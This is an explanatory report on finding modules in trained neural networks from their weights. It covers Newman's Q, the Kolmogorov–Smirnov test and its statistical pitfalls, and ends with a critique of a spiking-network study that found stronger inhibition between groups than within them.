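# Detecting modules in trained neural networks by comparing weights within and between groups of units

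## Modules, weights and the question being asked

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple elements, called units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are good enough. A trained network may have billions of weights, and a person can learn very little about how it does its task by reading them one at a time.

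So researchers look for coarser structure. If a network divided cleanly into groups of units, or modules, a person could inspect each module's function, then combine the findings to understand the whole network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the appeal of modularity. Researchers have similar hopes for other kinds of networks. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman suggested that tightly knit groups in a metabolic network could be evidence that the groups perform different functions somewhat independently.

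It is easy to confuse three claims about a group of units. The group is *separated*, or a structural module, if the weights inside it are strong and its weights to everything else are weak. It is *specialised*, or a functional module, if it does a job that the rest of the network does not do. It is *interpretable* if a person can say what it computes. Weights are direct evidence only of separation, and the rest of this report examines how far separation supports the other two claims.

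### From a network to a weight graph

A unit's activity is a single number. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it.

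The weights between six units that send signals to one another form a table called the weight matrix. Each row corresponds to a sending unit and each column to a receiving unit.

| from \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| **3** | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **4** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
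| **5** | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Column 1 lists the weights on unit 1's inputs from the other units. At each time step, unit 1 sums 0.7 times the previous activity of unit 2, −0.9 times that of unit 3, 0.1 times that of unit 4, its bias and any external input, then applies tanh to the total. A network with loops like these is called recurrent. Béna and Goodman (2021) used the same update rule in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, with 100 units in each of two groups.

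To look for groups, researchers redraw the matrix as a weight graph, with a point for each unit and a line between two units. The strength of the line is the size of the weight. Signals in a neural network travel one way along a connection, but the graph leaves out this direction. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) notes that most researchers in the area ignore direction for simplicity. Averaging the sizes of the two weights between each pair of units gives the following graph.

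| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| **2** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| **3** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| **4** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| **5** | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

The last column holds each unit's degree, the sum of its row. Units 1, 2 and 3 evidently form one group and units 4, 5 and 6 another. The six within-group pairs have weights of 0.7 or 0.8. The nine between-group pairs have weights of at most 0.2, and six of those weights are zero.

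The graph also drops the signs of the weights, so units 1 and 3 appear closely connected even though they strongly inhibit each other. *Mesoscopic analysis of networks* (2011) offers a measure for signed and directed weights in which positive weights pull units into the same group and negative weights push them apart. The right treatment depends on what the groups are for. Someone who wants to study the groups one at a time would want two units that inhibit each other in the same group, because they are not independent.

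### Newman's Q

Low between-group weight cannot be the whole test of a good division. Putting all six units in one group leaves no between-group weight at all, and nobody learns anything from it. Newman's remedy was to ask for less weight between the groups than chance would put there. This requires a null model, a description of what the data would look like without the structure in question. In Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, the resulting measure, the modularity Q, is equivalent to this:

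$$Q = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{g}\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{j\in g}\left(w_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{S}\right)$$

Here w<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the line between units i and j, d<sub>i</sub> is the degree of unit i, and S is the sum of all the degrees, which is twice the total strength of the lines. In the sums, i and j range independently over all the units in each group g, so only pairs inside a group count.

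The fraction d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>/S is the strength that the null model predicts between units i and j. *Community detection in graphs* (Fortunato, 2009) explains the null model as cutting every line in half and rejoining the loose ends at random, which keeps each unit's expected degree but removes the groups. In the example, the degrees add up to 10. Unit 1 has degree 1.7 and unit 2 has degree 1.6, so the null model predicts a strength of 1.7 × 1.6/10 = 0.27 between them, while the actual strength is 0.8. Between units 1 and 4, the null model predicts 0.29, and the actual strength is 0.1.

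For calculation by hand, Fortunato gives an equivalent sum over groups. For each group, take the share of all line strength that lies inside it, and subtract the square of the group's share of all degree. The lines in the example have a total strength of 5, of which each group contains 2.3, and each group holds half of the degree:

Q = (2.3/5 − 0.5²) + (2.3/5 − 0.5²) = 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42

Swap units 3 and 4 between the groups, and Q falls to −0.14. Put everything in one group and it is exactly zero.

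Newman's rule of thumb is that a Q of about 0.3 or more usually indicates a good division, and the example's 0.42 is above that. The maximum Q for g groups of equal size is 1 − 1/g, or 0.5 here. Fortunato warns against comparing Q between networks of very different sizes, since the best attainable value tends to rise with size. Another measure is the normalized cut, or n-cut, which is the share of each group's connection strength that leaves the group, summed over groups (0.16 in the example).

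### Networks built in layers

In the recurrent example, any unit can connect to any other, so the weights inside a group are those that connect its members. Many networks restrict which units can connect. In a feedforward network, for example, each layer feeds the next, and units in the same layer never connect.

Suppose that units 1 to 3 form one layer and units 4 to 6 the layer above, with no weights within a layer or running backwards. The only remaining weights are 0.1 from 1 to 4, 0.1 from 2 to 5 and 0.2 from 3 to 6. The old division into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} now has a Q of −0.5, because all the weight runs between its groups. Dividing the units into the pairs {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6} gives a Q of 0.625. These links looked negligible before, but their small size doesn't affect the result, because multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves Q unchanged, as *On the Complexity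 of Newman's Community Finding Approach* (2011) points out.

A group in a feedforward network must therefore span layers to have any within-group weights. Filan and colleagues build their graphs with lines only between units in adjacent layers. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, they treat each channel, the map of one filter's responses, as a unit. They set the strength of the line between two channels by adding up the absolute values in the slice of filter that joins them. They leave biases out of the graph.

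The alternative is to keep each group within a layer and change the criterion for grouping units. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) observe that nearly all standard methods assume more connections inside groups than between them, which is false for groups within a single layer. They group units whose connections to the layers above and below are similar. Such a group may be sensible, but it has no within-group weights to compare with the between-group weights.

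### Chance and size

A gap between within-group and between-group weights might be due to chance. The usual check is a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null model were true. For the recurrent example, the null model can be a random shuffle of the fifteen pair strengths over the fifteen pairs. There are 5,005 ways to choose which six pairs receive the six largest values, and only one puts all six inside the two groups, as observed. The p-value for the total within-group weight is therefore 1/5,005, or about 0.0002.

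Testing a grouping against shuffled weights assumes that someone chose the groups before looking at the weights. Six units can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so a search for the best split would find an equally clean one in ten times as many shuffles as a test of one fixed split. The result also depends on the null model. Shuffling the weights across all pairs of units preserves the set of weights but not the units' degrees, which Newman's null model preserves. Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer to test whether a trained network divides better than expected from its mix of large and small weights.

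An effect size measures how big a difference is, which a p-value does not do. In the example, the average weight is 0.77 within groups and 0.04 between groups, a gap that is obvious without statistics, but real cases are less clear. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* compares two samples with means of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 5 in each. The p-value is 0.65 with three observations per sample and 0.000001 with 300, though the difference is 0.4 standard deviations in both cases. Neural networks have far more weights to compare. Two adjacent layers of 256 units, the width that Filan and colleagues used in their simpler networks, share 65,536. At such sample sizes a trivial difference can produce a tiny p-value, so the effect size matters more. One measure of effect size is the KS distance, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of two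 samples.

### From separation to a job

Even if the groups are real and the gap is large, the groups may not do different things. Newman points out that heavy air traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo does not make the two cities similar or close. Likewise, a large weight shows that one unit can strongly influence another, but not that the two have the same function.

Specialisation is also a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "functional specialisation" when a function consistently recruits only part of the system, and "modularity" when this is very pronounced. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) list properties that such a module might have: it carries out a sub-function of the whole, responds to particular types of input, has restricted access to information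 from elsewhere, and can be damaged without stopping other modules from working.

Researchers can look for these properties by recording activity, but recordings show only correlation. The more direct method is lesioning, which means switching off a group of units and measuring what the network can no longer do. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) describes how psychologists have used such simulated damage to study how brain injury might produce particular deficits.

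If removing group A ruins task 1 and spares task 2, this is weak evidence that A is specialized for task 1, because task 1 may simply be harder and fail first under any damage. A double dissociation addresses this problem by also showing that removing group B harms task 2 and spares task 1. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* cites the textbook example from language, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience.

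In the earlier example of six recurrent units, the two trios have identical internal weights, and the links between them are symmetric. If both trios also have the same input, biases and starting state, units 4, 5 and 6 will have exactly the same activity as units 1, 2 and 3, respectively, at every step, so the network does the same computation twice. If the outputs draw equally on both trios, removing either one has exactly the same effect on every task, and no double dissociation is possible. The trios are therefore not specialised at all, although they are separated, with a Q of 0.42.

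The same six units can be given different external connections. Suppose units 1 to 3 receive the loudness of a sound, units 4 to 6 receive the brightness of a light, and each quantity has its own output. Removing units 1 to 3 now destroys the loudness output, while the brightness output loses only the faint signals that crossed between the trios. If the brightness output still works without those signals, the trios are specialised.

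The six-by-six matrix is the same in both networks, so Q and every other statistic computed from it are the same too. Adding the input and output weights to the graph would reveal the difference in this case, which is a good reason to include them where possible. But trained groups with separate inputs can still specialise only weakly when Q is high. Béna and Goodman found this in pairs of densely connected groups, each with its own input and output, even when Q exceeded 0.4, out of a possible 0.5.

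Specialisation also doesn't require separation. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a word-reading network that David Plaut trained in 1995 on concrete and abstract words. The concrete words had more features of meaning, made better use of the network's recurrent connections, and depended less on its feedforward ones. Lesions to the feedforward connections produced a relative deficit for abstract words, and lesions to the recurrent connections produced a relative deficit for concrete words. The usual reasoning would infer a module for each kind of word, but Plaut's network had no such modules. Even this gold-standard evidence therefore shows only that two tasks depend unequally on two parts, and leaves open whether each part belongs to one task. Saha and colleagues make a related point: a network's computation can be modular even if its individual units are not specialised.

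### From a job to an explanation

A specialised group of units may still be hard to understand. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) define a network as locally specialised to the extent that its parts perform some *comprehensible* sub-task. They concede that checking this directly would take a human judge, which is impractical at scale, so they measure two proxies: how much performance suffers without a group, and how consistently its units respond to the same features of the input.

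In the loudness network, lesions would show that the report on loudness needs units 1 to 3, but not whether those units average the last few readings, keep the loudest one, or respond to sudden changes. A patient person could work that out for three units from the matrix and the input weights. If there were three thousand units, the lesion result would be just as clear, but the computation might have no short description.

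## The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applied to weights

In the six-unit example, every within-group weight was larger than every between-group weight. In a trained network, the two sets may overlap, so a researcher needs a way to measure how different they are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed in the 1930s, does this without assuming that the weights follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose spiking network the next section describes, used it to compare weights within and between groups of units.

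### From two lists of weights to a p-value

The researcher first fixes the groups, on some basis other than the weights under test, because a search for well-separated groups can find a difference even in random weights. Every weight then goes into one of two lists, with m within-group weights in the first and n between-group weights in the second. For each list, the cumulative distribution at a size x is the share of the list that is no larger than x. It climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases. With F<sub>W</sub> for the within-group list and F<sub>B</sub> for the between-group list, the KS distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

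$$D = \max_x \left|F_W(x) - F_B(x)\right|$$

Suppose the four within-group weights have sizes 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the six between-group weights have sizes 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6.

| size x | within-group share up to x | between-group share up to x | gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2/6 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1/4 | 4/6 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
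| 0.6 | 1/4 | 6/6 | **0.75** |
| 0.7 | 2/4 | 6/6 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 6/6 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 4/4 | 6/6 | 0 |

The widest gap is at 0.6. All of the between-group weights are at or below 0.6, but only one of the four within-group weights is, so D = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide if both lists were independent draws from one distribution. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values*, explains how to find it by counting. Only the order of the weights affects D, and under the null model all 210 orderings of four W's and six B's are equally likely.

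For the between-group curve to lead by at least 0.75, at least five B's must come before the first W, or all six B's before the second W. Five orderings meet the first condition, seven meet the second and two meet both, so ten meet at least one. Reversing each of these puts the within-group curve ahead by the same amount, so the total is 20. The exact p-value is 20/210, or about 0.095.

For long lists there is an approximation, due to Smirnov:

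$$p \approx 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k-1}e^{-2k^2 N D^2}, \qquad N=\frac{mn}{m+n}$$

N is the effective sample size. When p is small, the first term, 2e<sup>−2ND²</sup>, is nearly the whole sum. In the example, N is 24/10 = 2.4 and the formula gives 0.13, well above the exact p-value of 0.095. Viehmann quotes the statistician J. L. Hodges, who found in the 1950s that the approximation was highly inaccurate when one sample had 12 entries and the other had 13 to 18. SciPy's *ks_2samp*, a standard Python implementation, attempts the exact calculation when both lists have fewer than 10,000 entries and otherwise uses the approximation.

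This is the two-sided test, which counts a gap in either direction, so a small p-value does not show that the within-group weights are larger. SciPy also returns the location and sign of the widest gap, which give the direction at that point, though the curves may cross elsewhere. A one-sided test counts gaps in one direction only. In the example, its p-value is 10/210, or 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, so choosing the side after looking at the data can turn a non-significant result into a significant one. The one-sided options are also easy to misread because they refer to the curves, and larger weights have a *lower* curve. To test whether within-group weights are larger, a SciPy user enters them first and chooses "less".

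### A small gap with a tiny p-value

Now suppose each list has 10,000 weights and D is 0.05. For example, 50% of the within-group weights and 55% of the between-group weights might fall below the size at which the two cumulative distributions differ most. N is 5,000, so p is about 2e<sup>−25</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>.

This p-value is billions of times smaller than the one in the ten-weight example, but the difference between the groups is also far smaller. If we choose one of the two lists by coin flip, draw a weight from it at random, and guess the list from the weight's size using the best single cutoff, we are right with probability (1 + D)/2. That is 87.5% when D is 0.75 and 52.5% when D is 0.05, compared with 50% for a random guess.

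If both lists double in length and the curves stay the same, D remains 0.05 and p falls to 4 × 10<sup>−22</sup>. D measures how far apart the two lists are, while p only measures how unlikely a gap that large would be by chance. Two adjacent layers of 256 units, each split evenly between two groups, have 32,768 weights in each list, so any D above about 0.011 gives p below 0.05. Someone looking for modules therefore needs a large D, not just a small p-value.

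### Other ways to compare two lists

The KS test responds to any difference between the distributions, whether in mean, spread or shape. For example, if half the within-group weights are very strong and half are close to zero, while all the between-group weights are moderate, the two means could be equal, but D would be 0.5. This breadth is useful when nobody knows what kind of difference to expect, but less so when the question is simply whether within-group weights are stronger, since the test can reject the null hypothesis for other reasons.

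The KS test can also be less sensitive than other tests to a difference in the typical size of weights within and between groups. In the ten-weight example, the mean is 0.7 within groups and 0.3 between them. Only six of the 210 ways to split the ten weights into lists of four and six give a difference in means of at least 0.4 in either direction, so a permutation test gives p = 0.029. The Mann–Whitney test compares every within-group weight with every between-group weight and counts how often the first is larger. Here it is larger in 22 of 24 comparisons, which gives an exact two-sided p-value of 8/210, or 0.038. Both p-values are below 0.05, while the KS test's is 0.095. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) includes a proof that, when the lists have unequal lengths, the KS test at some significance levels is less likely to detect certain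 real differences than to raise a false alarm.

D also cannot exceed 1. It is 1 in the six-unit network because the two lists of weights do not overlap, and it would still be 1 if all the within-group weights shrank to 0.21, just above the largest between-group weight. The Wasserstein distance, which is the total area between the two cumulative curves, would fall from 0.72 to 0.17. When the curves never cross, as here, this distance equals the difference in means. It has the same units as the weights, so it reflects the size of the difference but is hard to compare between networks whose weights have different scales.

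D is almost insensitive to a few very strong weights. If the two lists start out identical and a random 1% of the within-group weights are made 50 times larger, the within-group mean rises by about half, but D cannot exceed 0.01 because only 1% of the list has changed. Those few weights might carry much of the signal within the groups. *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2012) presents a variant that is more sensitive to gaps in the extreme tails. The Cramér–von Mises statistic, which *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) covers alongside D, adds up the squared gaps along the whole range, so it does not depend on a single point.

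### Choices that change the answer

Taking absolute values of the weights can change D because it can change their order. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number, or taking logarithms of positive weights, preserves the order and so leaves D unchanged. In the six-unit matrix, a third of the within-group weights are strongly negative, and D is 0.67 with signs kept and 1 with absolute values. If both lists are symmetric around zero, keeping the signs halves D. But if all the within-group weights were positive and all the between-group weights negative, with matching sizes, D would be 1 with signs and 0 without them. Absolute values are right for questions about connection strength, and signed weights for questions about excitation and inhibition.

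Pruning sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose that it removes 50% of the connections within groups and 90% of those between groups, and that the surviving weights have the same spread of sizes in both. With the zeros included, D for the absolute weights is 0.4. With the zeros left out, as in the weight plots of Zhu and colleagues, the difference disappears. Including the zeros mixes whether connections exist with how strong they are, so a careful study would report the share of zeros separately. Pairs of units that the architecture never allows to connect should be excluded from both the within-group and between-group weights.

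Zeros also create ties, which the standard p-value ignores because it is derived for continuous distributions. *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics* (2020) notes that in the related one-sample test, which compares a sample with a fixed distribution, p-values from discrete data are conservative, meaning too large. Zeimbekakis, Schifano and Yan (2024), in *On Misuses of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for One-Sample Goodness-of-Fit*, list discrete and rounded data among that test's common misuses. People often round the weights of large models to save memory, and storing each weight in four bits allows only sixteen distinct values.

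The typical size of a weight often depends on the width of the layer. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, gave the starting weights a variance of 1/N in a network of N units, so the standard deviation was 0.14 for 50 units and 0.10 for 100. Pooling layers with different scales can produce a difference between within-group and between-group weights that exists in none of the layers. Suppose all the weights in one layer are larger than all those in another, and neither layer has a within-group/between-group difference. If 80% of the within-group weights come from the layer with large weights, and 80% of the between-group weights come from the other, the pooled D is 0.6.

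Pooling weights across layers can also understate a difference. Suppose within-group weights are 0.02 and between-group weights are 0.01 in one layer, and 2 and 1 in another. D is 1 in each layer, but only 0.5 in the pool if there are equal numbers of all four kinds of weight. Computing D separately for each layer avoids both problems.

Scale can vary between units too. Many networks use units that pass on a positive total input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. It may well change D, though, because some of the weights grow and others shrink.

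Researchers often train the same design several times from different random starting weights. Pooling the weights from all the runs into two long lists makes p smaller, but the additional weights are not all independent evidence, and one unusual run can account for much of the difference between the lists. The alternative is to calculate one number per network, so that the sample size is the number of networks. Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, did this to test whether training had strengthened the connections in ten recurrent networks. The median absolute weight, with each median taken over tens of thousands of weights, was 0.136 before training and 0.147 after. They compared the ten pairs of medians and obtained p = 0.002, the smallest two-sided value that their test can give with ten pairs.

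### Weights that share a unit

The same problem exists inside a single network. The KS p-value assumes that every weight is an independent draw, but weights that share a unit generally are not. They may be independent when they are randomly initialized, but training makes them dependent. In gradient descent, each training example changes a weight in proportion to the sending unit's activity multiplied by an error signal at the receiving unit. A very active unit therefore tends to have large changes in all its outgoing weights at once.

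In an extreme case, each weight might be the sum of one number for its sender and one for its receiver. If each unit had the same number in both roles, a recurrent network of 100 units would have 9,900 weights but only 100 independent numbers. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019) use this kind of example in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* to show why precision generally grows with the number of units, not the number of pairs.

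They also measured the effect in real data on trade between countries, where each flow belongs to a pair of countries, as each weight belongs to a pair of units. They used the KS distance, D, to compare the sizes of export flows in consecutive years. Between 2016 and 2017, D was 0.012, and p was below 0.001 when the flows were treated as independent but 0.254 after allowing for shared countries. Between 2012 and 2013, D was 0.048 and p was below 0.001 either way. Their data compare the same pairs at two dates, so the size of the correction may be different for weights, but the cause is the same, because pairs of units also share members. Gleser and Moore (1983), in *The Effect of Dependence on Chi-Squared and Empiric Distribution Tests of Fit*, proved that tests of one sample against a family of distributions also reject a true null hypothesis too often under a condition of positive dependence.

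In the earlier example, if the 10,000 weights in each list carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, D = 0.05 would give a p-value of almost 1 instead of 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>.

Davezies and colleagues deal with the problem by resampling countries instead of flows. A similar approach for a network keeps the weight matrix fixed, randomly reassigns units to groups of the same sizes, and recalculates D each time. This keeps each unit's weights together. The p-value is the share of assignments with a D at least as large as the real one. Six units are too few to establish much, however clear the pattern looks. They can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, compared with 1/5,005 when the pair strengths were shuffled separately.

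Another option is to report the KS statistic, D, without a p-value. *Ubiquitous proximity to a critical state for collective neural activity* (2021), a study of recordings from mouse brains, uses D only as a distance between two sets of estimated couplings and notes that converting D to a probability requires independent measurements.

### The same weights in a different arrangement

Even a correct p-value for a large D concerns only two lists of weights, but a network's behaviour also depends on which units each weight connects. Laje and Buonomano demonstrated this with networks of 800 recurrent units. The random starting weights were strong enough to make the activity chaotic, so a tiny disturbance soon produced a completely different pattern. They recorded the two-second pattern that followed a brief input and trained the network to reproduce it from different starting states. Training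 reduced the average exponential rate at which nearby patterns separated from 7.1 per second to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They then shuffled the trained weights among the existing connections. This kept the same connections and the same set of weights, so the KS distance between the shuffled and original weights is exactly zero, but the network lost its stability. They show this for one network, in two runs without noise. This establishes that the overall distribution of weights did not produce the stability, but it does not show how often a shuffle would destroy it.

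Jarne's results support the same conclusion with the opposite case, in which networks learned a task while the distribution of their weights hardly changed. Jarne trained small recurrent networks on simple logical tasks, such as giving a high output only after pulses on both inputs, and found that the standard deviation of the recurrent weights changed by less than 0.5%.

Comparing within-group and between-group weights uses only one fact about each weight's position, which is whether it crosses a group boundary. Shuffling the within-group weights among themselves, and the between-group weights among themselves, would randomize the wiring inside every group but leave D and its p-value unchanged. Laje and Buonomano did not try this restricted shuffle, but they did apply the KS test to a quantity that depends on arrangement, the strength of the three-unit loops around each unit. Trained and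 shuffled networks differed on this measure in all ten cases, with every p-value below 0.002. The test can therefore detect arrangement when its input reflects arrangement, which a plain list of weights does not.

The full recurrent matrix also doesn't determine by itself whether activity is chaotic. When Laje and Buonomano gave the trained networks a second input that they had not used in training, the activity was still chaotic on average, with a separation rate of 3.1 per second. The recurrent weights were the same for both inputs.

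## A spiking network whose groups differ in their connections

Zhu, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Task success in trained spiking neural network models*, trained recurrent networks to report how dots were moving in a video. They used the KS test to compare the weights within and between two groups of units. All four tests gave tiny p-values, but the groups are not structural modules, because the inhibitory weights, the strongest in the network, were larger between the groups than within them.

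### The network and its task

Each unit in a spiking network keeps a running total of its weighted inputs, and this total leaks away over tens of milliseconds. When the total crosses a threshold, the unit sends out a brief pulse, or spike, instead of passing on a continuous number at every step. The threshold rises after each spike and then decays, so a unit that has just fired repeatedly needs a higher total to fire again.

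Each network had 240 excitatory units, whose outgoing weights were all positive, and 60 inhibitory units, whose outgoing weights were all negative. (One passage of the paper gives 100 inhibitory units, but the methods and results use 60.) Training could change the size of a weight but not its sign, a constraint that neuroscientists call Dale's law. The connections were sparse, as in mouse visual cortex. The share of possible connections that existed ranged from 16% for excitatory-to-excitatory connections to 28% for inhibitory-to-inhibitory ones. Inhibitory weights started ten times as strong as excitatory weights.

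Each trial was a four-second video of drifting dots. Either all the dots moved in the same direction or only 15% did, and in half the trials the video switched between these states at a random moment. A separate, pretrained network converted the video into spikes on 16 input channels. Every millisecond, a single output unit had to give 1 for one kind of motion and 0 for the other, and the researchers swapped the labels in some runs. Units that received input could not connect directly to the output, so the signal had to pass through the recurrent weights.

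In the 28 main runs, training reduced the sum of the squared output error and the squared gap between the network's average firing rate and a target of 20 spikes per second. The output error fell from 0.50 to 0.28, still above the 0.25 that a constant output of 0.5 would give. But the units did learn to distinguish the labels. Before training, excitatory units fired about equally for both. Afterwards, they averaged 27 spikes per second for label 1 and 11 for label 0.

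Zhu and colleagues assigned units to the 1 group or the 0 group according to which label raised their firing at the end of training. On average, the 1 group had 194 excitatory and 22 inhibitory units, the 0 group had 27 and 21, and the rest belonged to neither. This avoids circular testing because they grouped the units by firing, not by searching the weights for a division that would make the two lists differ.

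### Stronger inhibition between the groups

The researchers compared within-group and between-group weights separately for each type of connection. The table gives the average weights after training, in millivolts, with the p-value of each KS test.

| connection | within 0 group | within 1 group | from 0 to 1 | from 1 to 0 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excitatory to excitatory | 0.10 | 0.128 | 0.076 | 0.056 | 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
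| excitatory to inhibitory | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| inhibitory to excitatory | −0.52 | −0.61 | −0.94 | −1.0 | 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| inhibitory to inhibitory | −0.41 | −0.52 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |

On average, excitatory weights were stronger within groups, as one would expect of modules, but inhibitory weights were stronger between groups. During training, the ratio of between-group to within-group strength fell from 1.00 to 0.6 for excitatory weights and rose from 1.06 to 2.0 for inhibitory weights. The p-values in the four rows don't show the direction of the differences, and the smallest is for a case in which weights were stronger between groups.

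Neuroscientists call this arrangement push-pull. When the video shows motion with label 1, units in the 1 group excite one another, while the group's inhibitory units suppress the 0 group. Some of the suppressed units are inhibitory, so suppressing them reduces the inhibition on the 1 group. Each group's activity therefore depends heavily on the other's, and studying the 1 group in isolation would miss much of what controls it.

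Newman's Q leads to a similar conclusion. The average weights, group sizes and connection rates are enough to roughly estimate the total strength within and between the groups. If inhibition is counted by its absolute size, Q is about −0.05, which means there is slightly less strength within the groups than expected under the null model. A signed version of Q is positive because it treats mutual inhibition as a reason to put units in separate groups. A significant KS result is compatible with either a negative or a positive Q.

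Networks can also make decisions without this opposition. Roach, Churchland and Engel (2023), in *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits*, trained 150 non-spiking networks of 100 excitatory and 25 inhibitory units to report which of two inputs had the higher average. They grouped units by the choice each favoured. Excitatory-to-excitatory weights were only about a quarter as strong between groups as within them, a sharper contrast than in the spiking networks. Every network reached 85% correct, even though inhibitory weights onto excitatory units were, on average, almost equal within and between groups.

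Roach and colleagues explain this by two roles that inhibition plays in such circuits. Inhibition between groups helps one choice win, while inhibition within a group stops its units from exciting one another out of control. In a simplified mathematical model, circuits with weak within-group excitation needed inhibition between groups, and circuits with strong within-group excitation needed inhibition within them. Similarly, trained networks whose excitatory weights more strongly favoured a unit's own group tended to have inhibition that favoured it more too, with a correlation of 0.53 between the two measures. So whether inhibitory weights are stronger within or between groups depends on the rest of the circuit, and a network that performs its task well may show no difference.

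### What counted as one data point

Zhu and colleagues do not state what one data point was in their KS tests. It could have been a single weight or the average weight in one run. They also do not report the KS distance, D, or the sample size needed to recover D from the p-value.

The size of the difference between the lists depends on what each data point was. If each was a single weight and the lists pooled all 28 runs, each list had roughly 7,000 inhibitory-to-inhibitory weights. A p-value of 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> then implies a D of only about 0.07, so the best cutoff would correctly identify which list a weight came from about 53% of the time. If each data point was the average for one run, with 28 averages in each list, the same p-value implies a D of about 0.95, which is almost complete separation. For excitatory-to-excitatory weights, D would be about 0.015 in the first case and 0.7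 in the second.

The paper gives conflicting evidence about whether its KS tests used one value per run. Individual inhibitory-to-inhibitory weights had a standard deviation of about 2 after training, but the standard deviations in the table above are much smaller, such as 0.15 for weights within the 0 group. They therefore probably describe run averages, and the KS tests may have used the same averages. However, the researchers reported a p-value of 9 × 10<sup>−31</sup> when they compared the output errors of 28 runs with those of 18 runs of another design. A KS test on samples of 28 and 18 cannot give a p-value below about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, even if the samples do not overlap, so that comparison must have counted something more numerous than runs, probably trials.

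If the weight tests also pooled data within runs, their p-values are too small, because weights from one network are not independent. The ratios are better evidence. The inhibitory ratio averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.7, presumably across runs, so the average is well above 1 even when each of the 28 networks counts as one data point, though the pattern may have been weak in some of them.

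### Does the pattern belong to the task?

A second reason for caution about the groups is that the researchers chose them by activity rather than by weights, but activity depends partly on the weights. A unit that receives strong inhibition from units that fire for label 1 will tend to fire less for label 1, and so is more likely to land in the 0 group. Sorting units by activity could therefore produce some extra between-group inhibition even if training had done nothing to organise the network.

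Zhu and colleagues trained several other sets of networks that help test this and other explanations. The table gives the ratio of between-group to within-group strength before and after training.

| networks | runs | inhibitory ratio | excitatory ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| main design | 28 | 1.06 → 2.0 | 1.00 → 0.6 |
| trained on firing rate only | 38 | 1.04 → 1.03 | 1.00 → 1.05 |
| weaker starting inhibition | 21 | 1.12 → 2.00 | 0.92 → 0.47 |
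| weaker starting inhibition, signs free to change | 19 | 0.84 after training | 0.91 after training |
| two output units | 14 | 1.07 → 3.1 | 1.00 → 0.57 |
| no excitatory-to-excitatory connections | 18 | 1.06 → 1.0 | 1.01 → 1.1 |
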